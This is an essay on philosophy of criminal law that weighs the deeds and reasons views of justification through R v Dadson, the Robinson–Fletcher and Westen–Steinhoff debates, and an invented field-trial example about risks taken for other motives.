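# Deeds and Reasons: Whether Good Effects Can Justify a Risk Taken for Other Motives

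## Why a risk needs justifying, and how the two views divide

In ethics and criminal law, to justify conduct is to show that it was acceptable all things considered, even though there was reason to avoid it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what this requires. On the deeds view, the considerations that in fact favour an act justify it, whatever the agent knew or wanted. On the reasons view, an act is justified only if the agent acted for a consideration that justifies it.

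The two views disagree about cases where someone does something harmful or dangerous that also has large benefits, but does it for other reasons. A health official might quarantine a district to embarrass a rival and, in doing so, stop an epidemic. A company might seek profit or prestige by developing artificial intelligence that endangers the public but could also help cure diseases. Whether the benefits justify the conduct in these cases depends on both their size and which view is right.

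### Ordinary risks and the ones that need a defence

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. A driver on the way to buy milk may hit a cyclist, and a crane on a building site may drop its load into the street. Nobody expects the driver to justify each trip, partly because the danger of a single trip is tiny, and partly because most people who bear the danger of traffic also use the roads or rely on goods that lorries bring. The public has also settled, through licences, speed limits, building codes and insurance, how much danger it will accept and what care it expects in return. The justification for driving belongs to the practice as a whole, and a driver who keeps to the rules can rely on it without thinking about it.

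The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justifications and Reasons*, holds that an act needs justification, strictly speaking, only when there is some reason not to do it. A chance of killing somebody is always such a reason. For some risks an answer to that reason already exists, but not for the driver who goes through a village at twice the limit, or for the firm that releases a new substance into the air over a town. In these cases the danger is greater or of an unfamiliar kind, the people exposed to it may gain nothing, and no one has agreed on the terms, so whoever imposes the risk needs a justification of their own.

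A nineteenth-century prosecution of the city of Knoxville, reprinted in Joseph Henry Beale's Harvard casebook *A Selection of Cases and Other Authorities upon Criminal Law* (1894), shows how a risk can be justified. During a smallpox outbreak, clothing from the sick was burned, and the smoke drifted over people living nearby. A physician testified that the disease killed between a quarter and a half of those who caught it. The appeal court ordered a new trial, reasoning that if one may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, one may certainly spoil the air for a while to stop a plague. The judges required that the act be done with public authority, in good faith, by a method that medicine approved, with reasonable care for the neighbours, and for the public safety.

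Some of those conditions concern the effects of the burning, and others concern what the people who lit the fire were trying to do. The court did not need to separate the two kinds. The deeds view and the reasons view disagree about cases where one kind is met and the other is not.

### Justification, excuse, recklessness and two kinds of reason

The Knoxville fire illustrates Gardner's point that a justification defeats the reasons against an act without cancelling them. Even if the burning was right, it was still a pity that the neighbours breathed foul air. Gardner calls a justification complete when the reasons for the act are strong enough to prevail, and partial when they merely carry some weight.

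To excuse someone is to show that they are not to blame, even if their conduct was not justified. J. C. Smith (1989), in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*, contrasts two clear cases. A gaoler who locks up a prisoner on a court's orders is justified, since he does what society wants done. A nine-year-old who deliberately stabs a playmate to death is only excused, because nobody approves of the stabbing but English law sets the age of criminal responsibility at ten.

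The line is less clear between such extremes. Smith discusses a Canadian judge, Brian Dickson, who held that necessity (breaking the law in an emergency to avoid a worse harm) can excuse an act but never justify it, and that the act remains wrongful. Yet Dickson also said that we consider the actions of a driver who speeds an accident victim to hospital rightful. Smith could not reconcile the two statements, which do seem to contradict each other.

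Recklessness is consciously taking an unjustified risk of harm to others, as when a man fires a rifle across a road for fun, knowing that cars use it. A surgeon who operates on a lethal tumour, knowing that one patient in twenty dies on the table, also takes a risk consciously, but she is not reckless, because the operation is worth the danger. Whether a risk-taker was reckless therefore depends on what it takes to justify a risk, and the two views differ on this.

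A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent notices it. Thin ice is a reason for a skater to turn back even if she has not seen it. A motivating reason is a consideration for which the agent acts. The same skater may turn back because her hands are cold. Gardner calls normative reasons "guiding" and motivating reasons "explanatory", and other writers use other names for the same distinction.

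The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of a man named Lancelot, who campaigns to save the rainforest because he hopes to impress Guinevere. She is not impressed, but the campaign may still do good. The entry concludes that excellent reasons may justify what Lancelot does, even though they play no part in explaining why he does it. This supports the deeds view only weakly, because Lancelot's campaign endangers nobody. Calling it justified means only that there was good reason for it. Someone who holds the reasons view can agree with that and still ask more of a person who needs a defence for having harmed or endangered others.

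### The constable and the wood thief

At least those excuses that concern pressure on the will depend on what the agent knows. Smith imagines a man standing outside an enemy's house with a brick in his hand. A gunman behind him orders him to throw it through the window or be shot. The man is hard of hearing, notices nothing, and throws the brick out of spite. He cannot plead duress, because the threat had no effect on him. It is much less clear whether a justification works the same way, and debate on that question has centred on an English case of 1850, *R v Dadson*.

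George Dadson, a constable at Cranbrook in Kent, was guarding a copse with a loaded gun because thieves had been taking wood from it. William Waters came out carrying some of the wood, and Dadson called to him to stop. Waters ran, and Dadson, who had no other means of catching him, shot him in the leg.

The judges assumed that an officer could lawfully wound an escaping felon to arrest him, but not someone guilty of a lesser offence. Smith explains that stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief already had two convictions for it. Waters had repeated convictions, so he was a felon, and a constable could lawfully shoot him if there was no other way to stop him. Dadson did not know that Waters was a felon.

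At the trial Mr Justice Erle told the jury that neither Dadson's belief that it was his duty to fire nor a felony he was unaware of could justify the shot. The jury convicted him of shooting with intent to cause grievous bodily harm. Erle had doubts and put the case to his fellow judges, who unanimously upheld the conviction. No lawyer appeared to argue it. Chief Baron Pollock's answer for the judges, which Beale reprints in full, was that Dadson had no justification because Waters had not committed "a felony known to the prisoner at the time when he fired". Dadson went to prison for five days, according to a history of police firearms in the magazine Top Cover.

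Gardner finds two conditions in the ruling. The man shot must have been a felon, and the man shooting must have known or believed that he was. He adds that believing someone is a felon is not the same as shooting him because he is one. The judges needed only to say that Dadson's ignorance defeated his defence, and they did not say that knowledge would have saved it. The ruling therefore does not settle whether Dadson would have had a defence if he had known about Waters's record but fired because of an old grudge.

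Glanville Williams, a leading English scholar of criminal law, opposed the decision. He argued that if Dadson was guilty, then so is a British soldier who kills an enemy in battle while believing that he is killing his own drill sergeant, and that it would be preposterous to call that soldier a murderer. Smith replies that the soldier needs no defence, because part of the offence is missing. Murder means killing a person "under the Queen's peace", and an enemy fighting the Crown is not under it. Dadson, by contrast, did everything that the offence required unless the shot was lawful, which is the point in dispute.

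The reply deals with the soldier's case but does not show that the judges were right, and Smith does not claim that it does. He thinks that no rule of logic settles the matter and that the choice is one of policy. He prefers the ruling because it was pure chance that Waters turned out to be a felon, and this did not make Dadson's conduct any better.

In 1975, *Dadson* became the standard test of a wider dispute. Paul Robinson (1975) argued in *A Theory of Justification* that the criminal law should not concern itself with acts that turn out to be beneficial, and George Fletcher answered him in the same volume of the UCLA Law Review with *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason*. Robinson (1996) later named the two views the "deeds" and "reasons" theories in *Competing Theories of Justification*, where he defended the deeds theory. Gardner, in the same book, defended the reasons theory, arguing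 that a justification needs a normative reason that was also the agent's motivating reason.

More than forty years after the exchange began, Peter Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubted that any of the theorists could name a real case of the problem except, perhaps, *Dadson* itself. He thought it worth pursuing anyway, because the answer bears on whether wrongdoing depends only on what a person brings about or also on the state of mind behind it. Westen sided with Robinson but did not conclude that people like Dadson should go free, since someone who shoots another person while believing that he has no justification has at least attempted a crime.

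### The field trial

An important difference between Dadson's case and risk-taking is that the fact that might have justified him, Waters's convictions, already existed when he pulled the trigger. Someone who takes a risk for a possible benefit can point only to the chance of it. Westen considers only people who intend harm or know they are causing it, because he believes the moral issues are the same for people who merely risk it. He may be right, but that needs checking against an example in which both the harm and the benefit are uncertain. The example here is an invented field trial.

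A firm plans to test an engineered microbe in the open air, close to a town. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test goes wrong and kills 100 bystanders. There is also a 1 in 10 chance that it yields a treatment that saves 1,000 people. Multiplying each number of lives by its probability gives the expected figures, the averages one would see over a very long run of such trials:

- expected deaths: 1/1,000 × 100 = 0.1
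- expected lives saved: 1/10 × 1,000 = 100

The expected benefit is a thousand times the expected harm. Suppose too that no safer test offers the same chance of the treatment, so nobody can object that the danger was unnecessary. The bystanders have not agreed to the risk.

Averages don't show how a single trial is likely to go. If the accident and the discovery are independent, about 90 trials in 100 produce neither. About 10 in 100 produce the treatment and hurt nobody. About 1 in 1,100 kills people without producing the treatment, and only 1 in 10,000 does both. So in nine fatal accidents out of ten, the firm would have no treatment to weigh against the deaths, only the odds it started with.

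The first firm to complete such a trial wins a prize. The firm's owner could be any of three people, each of whom knows about the danger to the town and runs the same trial with the same precautions. The unknowing owner wants the prize and has never heard that the microbe might lead to a treatment. The indifferent owner has read the scientists' report on the treatment and accepts their odds, but does not care about the treatment and wants the prize. The third owner runs the trial for the sake of the treatment and would do so even without a prize.

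In their simplest forms, with the expected figures as the measure of harm and benefit, the two views judge the owners as follows.

| Owner | Knows of the treatment? | Acts for | Simplest deeds view | Simplest reasons view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing | No | The prize | Justified | Not justified |
| Indifferent | Yes | The prize | Justified | Not justified |
| Acting for the treatment | Yes | The treatment | Justified | Justified |

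On the deeds view, the risk is justified because the expected number of lives saved is 100 and the expected number of deaths is 0.1, and nothing about the owner affects that comparison. The reasons view also requires the expected lives saved to outweigh the expected deaths, but it adds a condition about the owner's motives. If the chance of a treatment were 1 in 100,000, the expected number of lives saved would drop to 0.01, a tenth of the expected deaths. The risk would then be unjustified on either view, even for an owner who cared only about curing people.

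Every owner takes the risk knowingly, so the table also shows which owners are reckless. None of them is reckless on the deeds view, but the unknowing and indifferent owners are reckless on the reasons view.

Both sets of verdicts are awkward. The townspeople face the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster whoever owns the firm, so it would be odd to tell them that the danger was acceptable under one owner and unacceptable under another. But the unknowing owner was willing, given what she knew, to risk a hundred lives for a trophy, and it is just as odd to say that a report she had never read justified her doing so.

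Like Dadson, she does not know the fact that might justify her act, though in her case that fact is the odds rather than a criminal record. The indifferent owner does know about the treatment, and the judges of 1850 left his kind of case open. His kind of case matters more in practice, because firms usually know what good their products might do.

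## The deeds view: the balance of harms and benefits decides

Paul Robinson, who has defended the deeds view since 1975, denies that it lets the unknowing owner off for risking a hundred lives to win a prize, though it seems to. He holds that calling her conduct justified leaves open whether she is to blame for it and whether a court may punish her.

### An act that does more good than harm

Robinson thought the purpose of criminal law was to prevent harm, not to punish evil intentions that hurt nobody. In 1975 he argued that each of the usual reasons for punishing people presupposes a harm. If courts convict people who have done no harm, convictions carry less stigma and do less to deter others. Offenders who have hurt nobody will feel wronged by their sentences and will be hard to reform. Retribution also requires a harm to punish. Robinson therefore wanted the criminal law to leave both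 beneficial and harmless acts alone.

He meant harm on balance. Someone who burns a neighbour's field to stop a forest fire from reaching a town destroys the crop, but saving the town outweighs that loss. In his 1996 chapter, Robinson said that a justified act either avoids a greater harm or advances a greater good. The second possibility matters for anyone who hopes to defend a risk by pointing to a new treatment.

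The balance can include more than a count of lives. Westen, who takes Robinson's side, points out that a simple count would let a surgeon cut up one healthy person to save five patients. He thinks we must also weigh whether the victim is wronged, whether the agent acts or merely fails to act, and how the harm comes about. Someone who holds the deeds view could therefore object to the field trial because the townspeople never agreed to the danger, without asking what the owner wanted.

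Robinson's argument from deterrence is weak when the agent doesn't know about the good his act will do. In Westen's example, Jack burns his neighbour Jane's cornfield out of malice, unaware that a forest fire is approaching, and creates a firebreak that saves the town. Jack decides on the same information as any other arsonist, so a threat of punishment would work on him in the same way, and no legislature could aim the threat only at arsonists whose fires do no good. The argument from retribution has a gap too, since many people think that punishment is a response to a wicked choice, and Jack made one. Robinson therefore turns to the law of attempt to deal with Jack.

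### Rules for the public and rules for the courts

In *Rules of Conduct and Principles of Adjudication*, Robinson (1990) says that criminal law has two jobs. It tells the public in advance what they may, must and must not do, and it guides prosecutors, juries and judges afterwards in deciding how much a person is to blame for breaking a rule. He thought the law failed to give the public clear rules because it mixed the two jobs.

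On this division, justifications belong to the rules of conduct and excuses to the rules of adjudication. The rule against burning other people's crops is incomplete without an exception for stopping a worse fire, and the public needs to know both. But when a court spares a nine-year-old who has stabbed a playmate, its decision does not permit anyone to stab.

Robinson's *Objective Versus Subjective Justification* (2009) accordingly defines conduct as justified if it follows the rule that we want people to follow in future. He was arguing against the view that people are justified whenever they reasonably believe they are. A police officer might shoot a man for pointing a gun at a cashier, then discover that the gun was a realistic toy. Few people would want to punish her. But if a court called the shooting justified, it would be telling the public that she did the right thing, when it meant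 only that she could not have known better. Jack's case is the reverse. Nobody should imitate his malice, but if a forest fire were approaching, we would want the next person to burn the same strip of corn.

Whether others should do as Jack did depends on how we describe his act. They should if he "burned a strip of corn in the path of a forest fire", but not if he "burned a neighbour's corn without checking whether it would do any good". A supporter of the reasons view can add that the exception people actually learn, that they may burn a field *in order to* stop a fire, already includes a purpose. Robinson describes the act without the agent's state of mind. This is reasonable for a public rule, but it assumes much of what he wants to prove.

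### People who help or resist

Bystanders also need to know whether they may join in or interfere. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Justification* explains that a person who uses justified force in self-defence acts lawfully. The aggressor is then usually understood to have no right to fight back. But the man with the toy gun may protect himself from the officer, because she is only excused. Robinson argues that his definition gives the right results both for unknowing agents and for those who assist or resist them.

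Suppose a woman on a hill can see both the forest fire and Jack with his matches. She should plainly let him carry on, and might even bring him petrol. She can work this out from the fires alone. If Jack's malice made the burning unlawful, she would seem to become an accomplice to arson by helping him, and to have a right to tackle him even though that would be bad for the town. Similarly, a technician at the field trial who has read the scientists' report can decide whether to help without knowing the owner's motives.

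Supporters of the reasons view can answer that the woman brings the petrol to save the town, so she is justified whether or not Jack is. Robinson's argument works only if her legal position depends on Jack's.

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone may resist a justified act. Jeff McMahan imagines a crew of five who must bomb a military target to save 100 civilians, though the bombs will also kill five innocent villagers. He thinks the villagers may not shoot the bombers down. Uwe Steinhoff thinks they may, and Westen is inclined to agree with him. If Steinhoff is right, the people living beside the field trial might be entitled to block it even though the firm is justified in running it.

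### Why the unknowing agent does not go free

If the criminal law should ignore harmless acts, it is not obvious why it should punish a would-be murderer who misses. Robinson answered in 1975 that attempts do an intangible harm to society, separate from the harm the offender intended. He called attempts and similar offences "harms in themselves". He can therefore say that someone who does a justified deed without knowing it is justified has also attempted a crime.

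Westen works this out in detail with an example from Steinhoff. Jill has always wanted to murder Earl because she dislikes his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder an innocent business rival at that moment, and shooting him was the only way to stop it.

Westen puts the case in two imaginary jurisdictions. Both define murder as unlawful killing with malice, and both take their law of attempt from the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states. Under the Code, people commit an attempt if they have the state of mind that the crime requires and do something they believe will bring about the forbidden result. In the first jurisdiction, a justification requires knowledge of the facts that justify, so Jill is guilty of murder. In the second it does not, so the killing was lawful. She is guilty of attempted murder in both, because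 she believed that she was killing a man without justification.

The dispute is therefore over which crime to convict her of. This matters mainly when courts punish an attempt more lightly than the completed crime, as they do for at least some crimes. Robinson and Darley (1998), in *Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality*, explain that the Code grades most attempts, including attempted arson, as seriously as the completed offence, but makes an exception for attempted murder. In a state that followed the Code exactly, Jill would gain from the deeds view and Jack would not.

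The solution also depends on a modern law of attempt. The older common law gave a defence to people who attempted something that could not have been a crime in the circumstances. Robinson and Darley cite a 1906 New York case in which Jaffe bought goods he believed were stolen. The owners had regained control of the goods before the sale, so they no longer counted as stolen, and the court held that he had not attempted to receive stolen property. By the same reasoning, if killing Earl was lawful, Jill could not have attempted an unlawful killing, and the deeds view really would set her free.

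A thief in Tel Aviv may have been a real unknowing agent, like Dadson. According to *It Takes A Thief*, a column from the Jewish educational institution Ohr Somayach, he took a good-looking bag from a beach, opened it at a crowded intersection and found a live bomb. He warned the people around him, and a bomb squad made it safe. Robinson's *The Bomb Thief and the Theory of Justification* (1997) also takes its title from a bomb thief. A religious column is thin evidence for the details, but if the story is accurate, taking the bag probably saved people on the beach. On the deeds view it was then a justified taking and an attempted theft, while on the reasons view it was theft. Yet the thief also carried a bomb into a crowd, so whether taking the bag did more good than harm, judged at the time he took it, depends on how likely he was to open it in time.

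The law of attempt may not cover people who take risks. Westen notes that most American jurisdictions convict people of attempt only if they act with purpose or knowledge, and that many punish reckless but harmless conduct as a separate offence, reckless endangerment. But on the deeds view the unknowing owner is not reckless. To punish her, legislators might have to extend the law of attempt to people who wrongly believe that their risk is unjustified. Westen thinks that such people are just as culpable morally, and that jurisdictions limit attempt to purpose and knowledge for administrative reasons. Colorado's statute is wider, covering anyone who acts with the kind of culpability that the completed offence requires.

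No such reform would cover the indifferent owner. He knows the odds, so he does not falsely believe that the risk is unjustified. Under the deeds view, he therefore could not be charged with an attempt.

### Relief and regret

Robinson's opponents can still ask why Jill, who has killed a man, should get the lighter penalty for an attempt. The legal philosopher Antony Duff has called the dispute over unknowing agents "irresoluble". Westen replies that it is irresoluble only as long as people fail to ask first why the law punishes completed crimes more severely than attempts.

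He finds both of the usual answers unsatisfactory. Some theorists hold that people deserve more punishment when they succeed. This fits what courts do, but it makes desert depend partly on luck. Others hold that desert depends only on what people choose and try to do, which seems fairer but doesn't explain what courts do.

Westen prefers a third answer, which he finds in Plato's *Laws*. Someone who does everything he can to commit murder deserves the full penalty whether or not the victim dies. But when the victim survives, the community may hold back part of the penalty to express its relief, even though the offender has not earned the reduction.

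Westen therefore tests a case by asking how a community that knew all the facts would feel about the result, as distinct from the offender. It would be furious with Jill but relieved that Earl died, since otherwise an innocent man would have died. It would also be relieved about Jack's fire. Jill and Jack should therefore both receive the penalty for an attempt.

In other cases the community feels neither relief nor regret. Two old enemies, both armed, run into each other by chance, and each decides at the same instant to shoot. One draws slightly faster and kills the other. Somebody was going to die either way, so the community has no reason to wish this shot had missed. In another case, a mother diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track to kill an enemy trapped there, then learns that her own child was on the main line. Steinhoff and the philosopher Jonathan Quong think a parent who knew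 about the child could permissibly have diverted the trolley. Westen argues that, if so, nobody can regret the result merely because this mother did not know, and that her crime is attempted murder.

In his last case, by contrast, the villagers below the bombers are angry because a small first bomb has killed some animals. They shoot the plane down in revenge, unaware that its next run would have killed them. They save their own five lives, but the five crew members and the 100 civilians die. A community might well wish that they had missed, even if villagers who knew about the danger would have had the right to fire. Westen accepts that a conviction for the completed crime may be right here, so he claims only that most unknowing agents, perhaps not all, should be punished for attempts.

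The test explains how someone can deserve a murderer's punishment yet reasonably receive less. Steinhoff objects that a community can regret many things, including that somebody tried to commit murder. Westen's distinction between anger at the agent and feelings about the result partly answers this objection, but it also means that how far the penalty drops depends only on the result. Someone who thinks a malicious killing is a worse result than a protective one will not accept that.

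The test is also of little use for judging risks, because relief and regret depend on what happened, not on whether the risk was acceptable to take. If the field trial killed 100 people and produced no treatment, the town would grieve however good the odds had been. If a pointless stunt happened to produce a cure, everyone would be glad of it.

### Steinhoff's objections

Steinhoff holds a mixed view, on which self-defence is justified only if the facts call for it and the defender knows that they do. He raised four objections to the deeds view in a manuscript on the ethics of self-defence. Westen answered them in the San Diego Law Review, and Steinhoff responded in the same issue with *Replies* (2018).

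One objection concerns ordinary speech. A man jumps from a window to crush somebody below, who happens to open an umbrella against the rain and so deflects him. Hardly anyone would say that the person with the umbrella acted in self-defence. Westen grants this and replies that "self-defence" can have a technical meaning in law. That seems a fair answer, since opening the umbrella may have been acceptable whatever we call it.

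The charge of incoherence is more serious. Steinhoff argues that if Jill's single shot was justified, it cannot also have been an unjustified attempted murder, so the deeds view must acquit her entirely. Westen calls this a category mistake. He says justification applies to crimes defined by the harm they do, whereas attempt is a crime of intention, and the act only shows that the offender was committed to carrying the intention out. In his view, once someone has acted on an intention to do unjustified harm, nothing that happens afterwards can justify the attempt.

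Steinhoff replies that the Code defines an attempt as something a person does or omits to do, and that people are right to be more relieved when a would-be killer never acts than when he swings a machete and misses. He adds that Robinson cannot use Westen's defence, because Robinson expressly denied that the law of attempt punishes bad intentions shown by acts. Robinson said that it punishes conduct for the harm it does to society. Jill's shot caused this intangible harm but also saved the rival's life. If saving the rival outweighs even Earl's death, it presumably outweighs the intangible harm too. By Robinson's 1975 principle, the criminal law should then not apply to her.

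This objection succeeds against Robinson's early theory. He could reply that saving the rival required a shot but not a malicious one, so the intangible harm was unnecessary. But then Jill's state of mind is part of what makes her deed harmful, and Robinson wanted to judge the deed without considering her state of mind. Westen avoids the problem by dropping the principle that every crime requires harm, and the deeds view is more consistent without that principle.

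Steinhoff and Westen also argue over whether an attempt can ever be justified. Steinhoff imagines a villain who will blow up New York if Kevin either makes no serious attempt to steal a Matisse or succeeds in stealing it. Kevin readdresses the envelope that holds the picture and hopes somebody will intercept it in time, and somebody does. Steinhoff concludes Kevin's attempt was justified. Westen thinks Kevin never committed the crime of attempt, because he chose the best course open to him and intended nothing unjustified.

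Westen describes a shopkeeper who fires at a fleeing shoplifter, knowing that the law forbids it, and misses. The noise brings the police, who notice a fire nearby and save several families. Nobody would say that this clears the shopkeeper of attempted murder. Steinhoff agrees, because the shopkeeper knew nothing about the fire. He adds a thief named Bob, who attempts the same theft as Kevin without knowing that a similar threat hangs over Hong Kong. Kevin should go free and Bob should not, and Steinhoff says that Westen cannot explain the difference. Westen never mentions Bob, but he writes in a footnote that a person is guilty of an attempt only if they have a guilty state of mind about the lack of justification. This would explain the difference, because Kevin believed that he was doing the right thing and Bob did not. The example therefore does not favour either side.

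Steinhoff thinks another problem is the most serious. Killing in self-defence must be necessary, and he argues that it almost never is if only the facts matter. If Jill had fired at exactly the right moment and angle, her bullet would have hit Earl's in mid-air and saved the rival without killing anybody. She could not have known how to do this, but on the deeds view her knowledge is supposed to be irrelevant.

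Westen replies that Steinhoff also requires the killing to be truly necessary, so the argument would defeat his view too. He then proposes a more sensible standard, the mildest act that was likely to work given the person's abilities. The community judges the likelihood as it stood at the time of the act, using everything it has learned since. Steinhoff is surprised that someone who judges by the facts would turn to probabilities. He also asks whether "likely" refers to what the person will probably do or to what the person can do. A frightened boxer may be certain to shoot a much smaller attacker whom he could easily knock out, but that does not make the shooting necessary. If the question is what the person can do, then Jill can fire at the right angle. This problem does not arise on Steinhoff's own view, because people cannot be morally required to use a method they have no way of identifying.

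His account of necessity is the neater of the two, but the deeds view can still hold if it relies on odds instead of facts. It has to use odds anyway for risks like the field trial, where the benefit is only a chance, and the odds can favour an act whether or not the agent knows them. Its supporters must then say whose information determines the odds.

Steinhoff also argues that a theory based on net harm cannot explain why necessity matters. Suppose a killer is about to murder ten people, and someone can stop him by either knocking him down or shooting him. Shooting him still saves nine lives on balance. Robinson's side can answer by comparing each act with the best alternative instead of with doing nothing. Then the benefits of a dangerous trial would not justify it if a safer trial offered the same chance of the treatment.

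Steinhoff's remaining objection is that morality should be able to tell people what to do. Suppose a man asks whether he may walk into a full theatre and shoot at random. Steinhoff says a defender of the deeds view must answer that it depends on whom he hits. Westen insists that he would give the same warning as Steinhoff, that people should not try to kill anyone when they believe, or ought to know, that they have no justification for it. Steinhoff answers that the man asked what he may do, and this warning covers only when he will be guilty.

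This is especially awkward for Robinson, because he recommends the deeds view as a source of clear public rules. His best defence is again to judge acts by their probable effects. A person who fires into a crowd is far more likely to hit an innocent spectator than a murderer, so the man in the theatre can know before he fires that shooting is clearly forbidden. The objection still applies to anyone who judges acts purely by how they turn out.

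### What ordinary people think

Both sides have claimed that most people share their intuitions. Robinson and Darley (1998), in *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, tested these claims using experimental methods from social science. They concluded that lay people's intuitions are consistent with the deeds theory and inconsistent with the reasons theory.

How much this proves depends on what they meant by the reasons theory. They define it as giving a defence to anyone who acts for the right reason, which generally means trying to avoid a greater harm. That includes the officer who was fooled by the toy gun. Gardner's version does not justify her, because it requires that the reason actually exist and that the agent act on it. The theories compare as follows.

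| Agent | Deeds theory | Reasons theory as Robinson and Darley define it | Gardner's reasons theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing (Jill) | Deed justified, but liable for an attempt | No justification | No justification |
| Reasonably mistaken (the officer) | Not justified, but may be excused | Justified | Not justified, but may be excused |

If ordinary people agree with the deeds theory about mistaken agents, they reject the theory that Robinson and Darley were testing but not Gardner's, because Gardner agrees with Robinson about the officer. Only judgements about unknowing agents like Jill count against Gardner. Even if people gave such agents a lighter sentence, that would not prove that they think the deed was justified. Steinhoff, for example, denies that Jill was justified but is content for a court to convict her only of attempted murder, because Earl had forfeited his right not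 to be killed.

Mistaken agents are hard to study for a different reason. The officer probably escapes punishment on every theory in the table, so asking people about her sentence cannot show whether they think she did the right thing or merely that she was not to blame. An ordinary "not guilty" verdict does not distinguish these views either, and Robinson and Darley went on to discuss reforming the forms of acquittal.

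Robinson and Darley's other study from the same year lends some support to Westen. They found that lay people agree with modern codes about the minimum required for criminal liability, which depends on the person's state of mind and willingness to act. But lay people want the actual harm to affect how much punishment is deserved. This fits convicting Jill but reducing her penalty, provided that people treat an outweighed harm like one that never happened.

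Being right about the facts does not seem to remove blame completely. Nobes (2023) describes an experiment in which Alicke and Davis (1989) told participants about Peter Garmess, who came home early, heard noises upstairs, fetched his gun and fired at a moving shadow. He killed a man who was, as he had assumed, a burglar. On scales from 0 to 10, participants gave him an average of 3.61 for blame and 2.53 for punishment. Unlike Jill, Garmess had guessed correctly what was going on, so the scores are not evidence for either view over the other. Participants may have disapproved of how little he knew when he fired, or doubted that he needed to kill a burglar at all.

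## The reasons view: the agent must act for what justifies the act

George Fletcher titled his 1975 reply to Robinson *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason*, a description that also fits Jack and his cornfield. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Justification*, he explained why people who act this way have no justification. Fletcher imagines a patient who hits his doctor, perhaps because he is angry about the fee he expects to pay. Unknown to the patient, the doctor was about to kill him by injecting air into his veins. Fletcher says the patient would have been justified in hitting the doctor if he had known this, but because he didn't, the assault is unjustified.

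Fletcher says that people who justifiably defend themselves exercise a privilege, and he thinks a justification is a good reason for doing what the law otherwise forbids. The doctor's plan would have been a good reason, but the patient could not act on it without knowing about it. Fletcher adds that most Western legal systems require people to know about the justifying circumstances and to act on them.

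He contrasts the patient with someone who shoots at a dead man he believes is alive. Whatever he believed, the shooter is not guilty of homicide, because he has not killed anybody. He needs no reason for breaking the rule against killing, since he has not broken it, whereas the patient needs a reason because he did break the rule against hitting people.

This argument is too quick, because Robinson could agree that the patient had no good reason in mind and still say that there was a good reason to hit the doctor, just as thin ice is a reason for a skater to turn back even before she sees it. A defender of the reasons view has to explain why a reason the agent never noticed cannot justify the act. Gardner's *Justifications and Reasons* tries to explain this.

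### From reasons to motives

Some philosophers avoid the dispute by recognising two kinds of justification, an objective kind that depends on normative reasons and a subjective kind that depends on motivating reasons. Gardner rejects this compromise because he thinks each kind supplies only half of a justification and the two halves must match.

Gardner first asks what normative reasons are meant to guide. One answer, which he associates with Kant, is that they guide people's motives, so a person follows a reason only by acting for it. If this were right, the reasons view would follow almost at once, because Jack did not burn the corn to save the town. But Gardner thinks this answer gives too small a role to reasons against an act. Nobody does something for a reason not to do it. A man who speeds to hospital with an accident victim does so despite the danger to pedestrians, not because of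 it. If reasons existed only to guide motives, that danger could count only indirectly, by affecting which reasons he should drive for.

Gardner therefore concludes that normative reasons guide actions. A skater who turns back because her hands are cold has done everything the thin ice gave her reason to do. He calls this the grain of truth in Robinson's position. It is a large concession because it implies that Jack also did what the forest fire gave him reason to do.

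Motives matter because reasons can influence people only by motivating them. If Jack has not noticed a forest fire, he can burn the right field only by luck. People who want to do what the reasons favour must therefore care about which reasons they act for. Gardner derives from this what he regards as a basic principle of practical rationality, that one should always act for some undefeated reason. A reason for an act is undefeated if it is permitted and belongs to a set of reasons that together weigh at least as much as the reasons against the act. Someone who acts for such a reason can be sure that the reasons against the act do not outweigh the reasons for it.

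An agent can satisfy this principle by acting for just one of the reasons that justify the act. In a restatement of his argument, Gardner imagines choosing between mowing the lawn and finishing a paper. It is a nice day, the grass needs cutting, he could do with the exercise and somebody has asked him to mow. If these reasons together outweigh the case for staying in, he may mow just because it is a nice day, without thinking about the other reasons or comparing his options. But if he mows at daybreak to annoy neighbours who do not deserve it, he is not justified, even if there were good enough reasons to mow at that hour.

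This assumes that reasons keep their force after a conflict. Gardner holds that only the reasons on the losing side are defeated, and that the agent can still act for any reason on the winning side. One might instead think that reasons for and against an act cancel out, so that the agent can act only for those that were not needed to outweigh the opposing reasons.

Gardner's last step concerns what people can say in their own defence. Suppose Jack, on trial for arson, points to the forest fire. By Gardner's principle, Jack should have acted for some undefeated reason, so the court can ask him which one. If he can name one, that reason completes his justification, and Gardner thinks the fire adds nothing. If he cannot, the fire does not help him.

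### Good and bad side effects

According to Gardner, then, bad effects count against an act whether or not the agent intended them, but good effects count in its favour only if the agent did. Nobody can act for the reasons against their own act, such as the harm it does, so it would make no sense to count harms only when they motivate the agent. Benefits can motivate the agent, and Gardner's principle requires that at least one does.

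In the field trial, the expected deaths therefore count against the unknowing owner, even though she does not want anybody to die. The expected lives saved do not count in her favour, because only the owner who acts for the sake of the treatment can cite them.

Anyone who cites the expected number of lives saved treats the chance of a treatment as a reason in itself. In *Reply to Critics*, Gardner (2007) left open whether chances can be reasons, but admitted some sympathy for the view that only what actually happens counts.

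The unknowing owner could meet the condition about motives without knowing much more. Gardner says that people act on what they believe, and he counts anything from a firm conviction to the merest inkling as belief. He discusses an English statute of 1984 that made some arrests lawful even if the officer had no reasonable suspicion, provided that the suspect turned out to have committed an offence. Gardner says that an officer who makes such an arrest on a hunch still acts for the right reason, because he acts on what he has a hunch about. By the same reasoning, an owner who had not read the scientists' report could be justified if he guessed that the microbe might lead to a treatment and ran the trial for that reason.

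This weakens Smith's argument for the ruling in *Dadson*, which relied on the role of chance in the case. A constable who shoots someone on a hunch that he is a felon, and happens to be right, is also lucky. Under the reasons view, people who never thought of the justifying fact have no justification, but people who merely guessed it still can.

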